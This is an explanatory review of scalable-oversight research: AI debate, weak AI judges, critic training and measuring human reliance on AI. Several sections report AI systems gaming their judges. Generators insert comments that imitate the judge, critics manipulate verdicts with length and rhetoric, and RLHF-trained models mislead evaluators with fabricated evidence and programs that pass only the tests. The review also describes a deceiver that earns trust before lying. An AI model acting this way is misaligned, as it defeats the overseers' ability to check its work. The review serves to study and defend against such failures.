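Voting probably added only a few points. The 324 individual judges were right 58.6% of the time after a debate. The formula for three independent informants gives 62.8% for a majority of three such judges, almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Voting also makes the improvement look larger than it was for individuals, because when most judges start out wrong, a majority vote is wrong even more often than a single judge.

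A panel's accuracy depended more on its members than on how it counted their votes. With votes weighted by confidence, panels in which most members had started with the true general belief were right 86% of the time after the debate, while the other panels were right 44% of the time. The researchers had set up equal numbers of both kinds of panel, but an overseer who recruits judges for a real question won't know which kind he has.

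Discussion did not help the human judges. In one condition, two to four people who had read a debate talked it over in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

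AI judges on a panel tended to make the same errors, which makes counting their votes less informative, as with any group of similar informants. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority often gave way, whether or not they were right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models from several companies. However, the researchers also gave members of these panels different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the gain may not come from mixing models.

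### What argument adds to a choice between informants

In the conflicting-informants task the two women contradict each other but don't argue, so the child has to rely on what she knows about them, such as who was right before. The judge of an AI debate usually can't do this. In Khan's and Carro's experiments the two debaters were copies of the same model, with the same record and much the same manner. In every debate one of them was wrong, so the judge couldn't have chosen between them by their record, however good it was, and had to go by what they said about the claim.

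Debate is useful against an informant who builds up a good record so that one later lie will be believed, since a good record gives neither copy an advantage over the other. But judging a debate is harder than relying on a record. Children can follow a perfect record before they can reliably tell a good explanation from a long circular one. Presentation can sway adults too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories and found that rhetorical style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards whichever side used it, whether or not that side was right.

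Argument helps most when it leads to something the judge can check. If the two women argued about the squeegee, the girl would learn nothing from hearing them repeat "toma" and "gobi" more forcefully, but she would learn a lot if one of them showed her the label on the packet. The quotations likewise gave judges who couldn't see the story something to check. When two AI systems disagree about a repair, the reviewer can make them keep arguing until they disagree about the result of a test he can run himself.

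## Using a weaker AI as the judge and training on its verdicts

Training an AI system takes many thousands of verdicts, and a person who spends ten minutes judging each debate can give only six an hour. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a small training run of about 100 steps with 512 debates in each. At ten minutes per debate, human judges would have needed more than 8,500 hours, so an AI model gave the verdicts instead.

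Developers don't need a judge when a program can check the answers. But most tasks have parts that no program can check, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on an AI judge's verdicts). Tests can show that a program works, for example, but not that other programmers will find it easy to maintain. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of words or word fragments, far more than a person could read in time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect developers to use their current AI systems to judge the next ones, while people design the rules and audit the results.

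An AI judge will usually be weaker than the system it judges, since developers expect the newer system to be better. Wells and colleagues think developers may prefer to use their strongest model as the judge. The system in training could still overtake that model. Experiments with weak AI judges are also a cheap substitute for experiments in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

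### How a verdict becomes a reward

In a common method, the system writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. If the judge votes eight times on an answer and accepts it six times, the answer gets a reward of 0.75. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of plainly written wrong ones and 60% of wrong ones that sound authoritative. On a question the system sometimes gets right, training favours the right answers because they get the highest average reward. On a question it never gets right, the system can increase its average reward only by sounding authoritative, which raises it from 0.2 to 0.6. This habit can then spread to other questions. Such reward hacking requires no intention to deceive.

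### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had AI models judge debates on nine sets of questions between models that were mostly stronger than the judge. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, as in the earlier experiments with hidden stories. In the other six, which included maths, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

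Debate beat consultancy on every set, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline. Debate beat that baseline when the article was hidden from the judge, though showing the judge the article worked better than debate. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges a small advantage or none. Much of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from passing information to the judge, which doesn't help a judge who already has the information but can't follow the reasoning.

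Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge found the consultant equally convincing whether its chosen answer was right or wrong, so training on these verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

With newer models, debate sometimes helped even when nothing was hidden from the judge. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong. The tasks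 were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges in a way that penalises approving everything. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the verdict "incorrect", precision is the share of rejected solutions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 44%.

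The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the solution itself when its verdict was correct, without a critic and with one.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
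| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The first gain depended partly on the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with simpler ones. In the three pairs where debate helped, it lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and left its rejection rate for correct solutions about the same. That is useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the system to produce more like it.

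In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge working alone, and the critic in the last pair was better by only 0.7 points. The judges in the successful pairs also checked the critic's claims. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input. The judges in the other two pairs checked less when they had a critic, and instead summarised its objections as testimony.

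These conditions are plausible, but five pairs can't establish them. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so either might be the one that matters, or both might reflect the models' general ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later described the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge. A reader pointed out in a comment on the paper that each judge came from the same family as its critic, so the two might miss the same errors. The researchers replied that they thought this likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

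Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. The theory of debate relies on several rounds to narrow a dispute, but here one independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the verdicts, so further rounds might still matter in training.

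After seeing the critic's opening, the judges in the successful pairs scored within 3 points of the critic. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly. The judge is needed if the critic might mislead. But nobody had trained these critics to win, so the experiment can't show how well the judges would resist a critic trained to do so.

### Letting the experts settle it

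A judge who can't follow an argument between two experts might do better if the experts settle it themselves. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two strong models look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either model can switch to the other's answer. The researchers compared this with a debate in which both models had to keep defending their original answers. They used 620 difficult questions on which the models disagreed and one was right.

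Weak AI judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after the experts debated, and 62.1% after the experts cooperated. Picking randomly between the experts' two answers would have been right 50% of the time, so on average the debates did not help these judges choose. Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different ability, using one pair of experts. Cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about 3 points for the stronger ones.

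The judge contributed very little to this result. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The better expert in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time on its own, slightly more often than the judge was after cooperation. The method therefore in effect delegates the decision to the experts, which may be sensible if both are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume, and the judge doesn't know which is better. If both experts settle on a wrong answer, the judge will almost certainly accept it.

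### Training on human approval

None of the systems these judges evaluated could learn from the judge's verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a system does learn from them (RLHF is this kind of training, using human feedback). They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the reward came from a separate model that predicted human judgements. For the programs, it came from passing the two simplest tests available, because people asked to check programs mostly relied on a few simple tests.

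People then evaluated answers from before and after training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each story question, with the text in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The share of answers they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct hardly rose. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
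|---|---|---|
| Stories, predicted verdicts on answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, predicted general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Even if the students had accepted every correct program, their approval would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 3.4 before training and 2.1 after it. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

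The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They contradicted themselves less often and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics in one case. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training usually failed the first. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58%.

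Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the software cut stories of around 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't have enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward was given none of the story. Under these conditions, a system can only learn to make its answers more persuasive, not more accurate.

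Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the text again, the newer model learned little, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

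*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that common training software often shortens texts and that withholding the story from the reward model represents people who have no time to check a long document. This is reasonable for the judge, because an overseer may well be unable to check an answer, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the system that has to answer. The story experiments therefore show what training can do when the information needed to answer correctly is unavailable, but not how often ordinary training has this effect.

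The programming result is more robust. The software shortened about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if faults like this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead those people.

### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but for years most experiments only tested it on systems that had already been trained. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first evidence that training models to win debates makes a judge's verdicts more accurate. Each debate was about a story that the judge could not see.

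*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports a test without hidden information. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model wrote a solution as the generator, then a short critique of that solution as the critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

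The judge voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. One comparison run used the same judge without a critic, and another replaced the judge with a program that had the true answers. In the runs with a judge, the researchers used the true answers only to measure results.

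Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small and comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

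The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its highest level, but without one, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. This matters because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

To track the judge's own performance, the researchers used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The calculation multiplies the correct acceptances by the correct rejections, subtracts the product of the two kinds of mistake, and divides by the square root of the product of four totals (solutions accepted, rejected, correct and wrong):

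(63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 28 × 70 × 30) ≈ 0.61

If the generator then learns to get 24 of the 30 wrong solutions accepted, the coefficient falls to about 0.14. But the approval rate rises from 72% to 87%, so a developer who saw only the rewards would think training was going well.

In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the generator still took shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks, and the judge kept working through solutions step by step.

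Letting the generator reply to the critique helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The generator then learned to fool it faster, and a single critique gave less protection than before. Adding the reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

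Rewards also mattered more than instructions. When told to give wrong answers, the generator did so at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to solve the problems anyway, and its peak accuracy was close to that of a generator with normal instructions. This is encouraging, but the experiment did not test whether training could remove a bad habit acquired in earlier training, which is probably harder than learning to disobey an instruction.

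### When the critic fools the judge

The critic also gets a higher reward by fooling the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited each critique to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that, without a restriction like this, debate training will by default teach the players to exploit the judge. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

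Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and complained about ambiguous wording. In some runs the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic in principle, because a developer discards the critic after training and keeps only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty, but they admit that their critic's empty rhetoric fell short of this.

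It may be harder to convince the judge of the truth than to discover it. In a separate test with true answers, the critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. A more knowledgeable critic may therefore not help much unless the judge can follow its reasoning.

Wells and colleagues also trained a generator and a critic on competition mathematics, but their judge got worse. The generator's accuracy rose. With a weak judge, its final accuracy was between the results of training without a critic and training on true answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer debates, it agreed that a solution was correct and then attacked it in its final turn.

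The generator could keep improving because training rewarded each solution relative to others for the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns more than a wrong one on average. The verdicts are then almost useless for telling whether a particular solution is right, but training on them can still improve the generator.

Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules. Their critic always gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, lost nothing by being dishonest, and had the last word. They suggest penalizing criticism that the generator can show to be false, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. The results they show come from a single random starting point, and they put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

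According to Kenton and colleagues, the model that Wells's team used could already solve most of the problems, so the team weakened it by limiting its reasoning. The limit on the critic's length may matter too. Wells's critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, roughly four times Kenton's longest limit. Both teams agree that a critic rewarded only for winning will learn to manipulate the judge. Their results differ on whether the judge can stay accurate despite this, and Kenton's suggests that it can if the rules restrict the critic enough.

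It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that an untrained critic did no better than no critic. Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which an untrained critic may do better than a trained one. A developer would prefer that result, because a critic that isn't trained on the judge's verdicts doesn't learn to exploit them.

### Cues that lose their value

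Suppose a cue, such as a detailed explanation, appears in 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 4, so a judge that starts out 50% confident in an answer should be 80% confident after seeing the cue. If the judge rewards the cue, training can teach the informant to include it in every answer. The ratio is then 1 and the judge should stay at 50%, but a judge that still uses the old ratio will be 80% confident.

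A cue loses its value faster when the system can easily produce it without being right. A confident tone is easy to produce whether or not the answer is correct. A test result is harder to fake, but Wen's models still learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to choose. A good track record can also become a poor guide if the system earned it before learning what the judge overlooks.

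A trick that fools the judge can also be easier to learn than the task itself. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, reward on new problems fell more for a model trained on true answers than for one trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every problem, so one trick works everywhere, while mathematical skill varies more from problem to problem. They also had the judge pick the better of two solutions, a common way of collecting human feedback, and the model learned to exploit it even faster. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) found that training fooled judges less deeply if they had been better beforehand at telling right answers from wrong ones.

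Cues can become less reliable through selection as well as training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, had a model write up to 20 solutions to each of ten coding problems and kept the one most likely to convince the judge. When there were more solutions to choose from, the chosen one was more likely to convince the judge but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, though ten problems are too few to show how general the result is.

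The software reviewer faces the same risk even if he never trains anything. If he asks for 20 versions of a repair and picks the one with the most convincing explanation, he is selecting for persuasiveness and may end up with a faulty repair. He would do better to choose using tests the AI system can't predict, then check the chosen repair with new tests.

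## Deciding how far to rely, and testing the whole procedure

Track records, stated confidence and other cues help a judge estimate how likely a claim is to be true. The judge must then decide whether the claim is likely enough to act on, which depends on how much harm it would do if it were false.

### The decision rule

Suppose the judge gains *b* by accepting a true claim, loses *c* by accepting a false one, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting a claim. If the claim has a probability *p* of being true, accepting it brings *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. The judge should therefore accept it when

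*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a bad repair would do the software reviewer four times as much harm as a good one would benefit him, he should accept a repair only if it is more than 80% likely to work. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the repair must be more than 99% likely to work. In general, the posterior odds that the repair works must exceed *c*/*b*, where *c* is the harm from a bad repair and *b* is the benefit from a good one. A reviewer who starts at even odds therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4 when the harm is four times the benefit.

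He may also be able to check the repair first. A perfect check that costs *k* saves him *c* whenever the repair is bad, so checking beats accepting unchecked when

*k* < (1 − *p*)*c*

Checking must also be better than rejecting the repair unseen, which is true when *k* < *pb*. With *b* = 1, *c* = 4 and *k* = 0.2, the reviewer should check repairs that are between 20% and 95% likely to work. He should reject repairs below that range and accept repairs above it, in both cases without checking. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives the same two limits for readers who can ignore, verify or trust what they read.

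*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applied this reasoning to an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing nine financial figures. The model was told that looking up a figure takes 3 minutes and that a missed error wastes 10 hours. Looking up all nine takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model used partial checks too little, though this did little harm in this task. Partial checks are often a sensible compromise because the first errors are usually the easiest to find. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) notes that deeper checks may require redoing the work or consulting an expert.

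### When the check makes mistakes

Most checks miss some errors and raise some false alarms. Suppose an AI system writes 100 repairs, of which 90 work. The reviewer's check catches 60% of the bad repairs but also rejects 10% of the good ones. He accepts 81 good repairs and 4 bad ones, so about 95% of the repairs he accepts work. But he decides correctly in only 87 cases, and would have been right in 90 if he had accepted everything.

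With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, checking scores 81 − 16 = 65, while accepting everything scores 90 − 40 = 50. The check stops six bad repairs but also rejects nine good ones, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad repair is more than 1.5 times the gain from a good one. If the loss and the gain were equal, the reviewer should ignore his own check, because a repair that fails it still has a 60% chance of working and he would need only 50% to accept it. Even when the loss is four times the gain, checking adds just 15 units over 100 repairs, so it isn't worthwhile if each check costs more than 0.15 units.

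Now suppose that only half of the system's repairs work. The reviewer accepts 45 good ones and 20 bad ones, so his score is 45 − 80 = −35, and he would do better to reject everything. The check may still seem more useful than before, because he decides correctly in 75 cases, compared with 50 for accepting everything. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and he needs 4. If he added a second check of the same quality that made independent mistakes, the ratio for passing both would be about 5 and his score would rise to 8.5.

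The table shows the scores with one check, including for a system whose repairs almost always work.

| Repairs that work | Reject everything | Accept everything | Accept what passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −150 | −35 |
| 90% | 0 | 50 | 65 |
| 99% | 0 | 95 | 87.5 |

Given these harms and benefits, the check is worth using only if between 64% and 96% of repairs work. When 99% work, it rejects about ten good repairs and catches fewer than one bad one. The reviewer should then stop using it, unless a bad repair does more than 16.5 times as much harm as a good one does good.

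### How well people strike the balance

People rarely know these rates, and they often do worse than if they had followed the AI system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It reports Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI system alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

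Combining people with an AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI system was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69% and 90%.

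If the people's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of the two was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People therefore came close to the best possible result on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better by always following the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, a judge who knows less than the informant is also bad at deciding when to overrule it.

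Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

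These averages combine *over-reliance* (accepting wrong advice) and *under-reliance* (rejecting correct advice). *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

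*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model may have rejected good advice or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

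Experience with an adviser helps if people find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. In one experiment, some of them then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. With each student, the model argued either for the right answer to all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer to all four. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued against that answer. The table shows how often students gave it up.

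| | Adviser had been right | Adviser had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, so students without feedback showed no sign of distinguishing a perfect adviser from one that was always wrong. The 67% in the top row is harder to call a mistake, because those students had just seen the adviser get four out of four right, including two questions on which they had been confidently wrong. It was reasonable for them to defer to it, but a deceiver could exploit that by answering correctly until it was trusted.

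Students trusted the adviser from the start, and trusted it less once they saw errors. In an earlier experiment with feedback, students noticed that the bad adviser was often wrong but couldn't tell why. As explanations, they rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9 on a seven-point scale. A judge who can't distinguish the two doesn't know whether the adviser's next error will come at random or when it does the most damage.

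Under the decision rule, people should also be more careful when more is at stake. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answers, but their checking was not systematic.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers often define *appropriate reliance* as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Ten used a pair of measures that require people to give an answer before they see the AI's:

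- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

The person's first answer matters because we can't infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Answering first may also help people, since Raees and Papangelis list it, along with second opinions, among the methods that improved reliance. Showing people how uncertain the AI was had no effect.

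Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that such definitions judge a decision by how it turned out. A person who follows advice that is 95% likely to be right has decided well even if the advice proves wrong. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

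Suppose the reviewer and an AI system disagree about whether each of 100 repairs is safe. Sixty are routine, and the AI is right about 54 of them. The other 40 are unusual, and the AI is right about only 16, while the reviewer is right about the other 24. The best policy is for the reviewer to follow the AI on the routine repairs and his own judgment on the unusual ones, which gives 54 + 24 = 78 right decisions. Instead, he follows the AI 80% of the time on both kinds and gets 62 right.

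An ideal decision-maker who also followed the AI 80 times would do so on all 60 routine repairs and 20 of the unusual ones, and get 74 right. The reviewer's reliance loss is therefore 78 − 74 = 4, and his discrimination loss is 74 − 62 = 12. Telling him only to trust the AI less might not improve his decisions, because he needs to learn which repairs are unusual.

If he followed the AI every time, he would get 70 right, eight more than he does now. The usual measures would mislead here, because he accepts wrong advice 24 times and rejects right advice 14 times, which makes over-reliance look like the main problem.

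### Dividing the work between people and AI

A judge can avoid some of these mistakes by deciding in advance who handles which cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker looked up each sentence, gave 50 verdicts and took the majority. Its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with that majority. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

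The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose a threshold that worked well on the same sentences. The method works only if the AI's confidence helps predict whether it is right, and if people's accuracy falls less than the AI's on sentences that are difficult for the AI.

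They then gave people the AI's help with the difficult sentences. When people saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right but worse if it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy stayed about the same (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). People could judge this evidence for themselves, as judges could with the quotations in debates about a hidden story.

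With this help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the increase, because the people with help did their work later than those without. In a still later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help. By then, the quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

The division of work will have to change as AI systems improve. In an online discussion with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a reader argued that an AI able to predict a human committee's verdict would make the committee unnecessary. The researchers replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate.

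### Testing the procedure

The reviewer can test his whole procedure on old repairs whose quality someone else knows. Each comparison reveals a different failure.

| Test | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare with accepting everything | The judge loses more by rejecting good claims than he saves by catching bad ones |
| Compare with rejecting everything | The claims he accepts do more harm than good |
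| Compare with the judge working alone | The informant adds nothing, or talks him out of right answers |
| Count false acceptances and false rejections separately | The procedure has made him stricter or more lenient without making him better at telling good claims from bad |
| Include many cases where the informant is wrong | He agrees with nearly everything, and an accurate informant hides it |
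| Include cases where the informant tries to mislead | He catches slips but not lies |
| Repeat with more capable informants | He can no longer detect the errors, or his check now does more harm than good |

Many procedures fail the first test. For example, the people who questioned a model in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues would have been right more often if they had always deferred to it. If a procedure includes a critic, the tester should also try using the critic's verdicts directly, because the judges who benefited most from a critic did little better or worse than the critic itself.

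But always deferring can win on accuracy while providing no protection. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that current models are truthful enough for a judge who believes everything to beat more careful procedures. They propose measuring how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

log(belief in the AI's answer when it is true) − log(belief in the AI's answer when it is false)

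If a judge gives an AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, it is 0. The measure doesn't depend on how often the AI is right, so it can reveal when a procedure works only because the AI is usually honest. In a small experiment with 100 maths problems, debate did best on this measure. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide without hearing the AI.

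Finding enough wrong answers takes planning. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 100 old repairs include only about ten bad ones. A reviewer who catches six of the ten could have a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%. If he catches 60 out of 100 bad repairs, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. He can measure his two error rates on a set with many bad repairs, then use the AI's actual accuracy to estimate how he would score in practice. But people who see many errors become more suspicious, like the children who checked more zorpies after hearing false statements, so some of the testing should use a realistic share of bad repairs.

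The tests should also record the judge's confidence, because a judge who accepts only what he feels sure about needs to know how often he is right when he feels sure. Even after a debate, he may be right less often in those cases than he expects.

To test the procedure against deception, the tester can have an AI argue for answers it knows are wrong. Some of the lies should come after a run of true answers and on the questions with the most at stake, because a capable deceiver would lie at those points. Such tests are limited because they assume that a model told to lie behaves like one that has its own reasons to, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained against this particular judge might find weaknesses that a model following instructions would miss.

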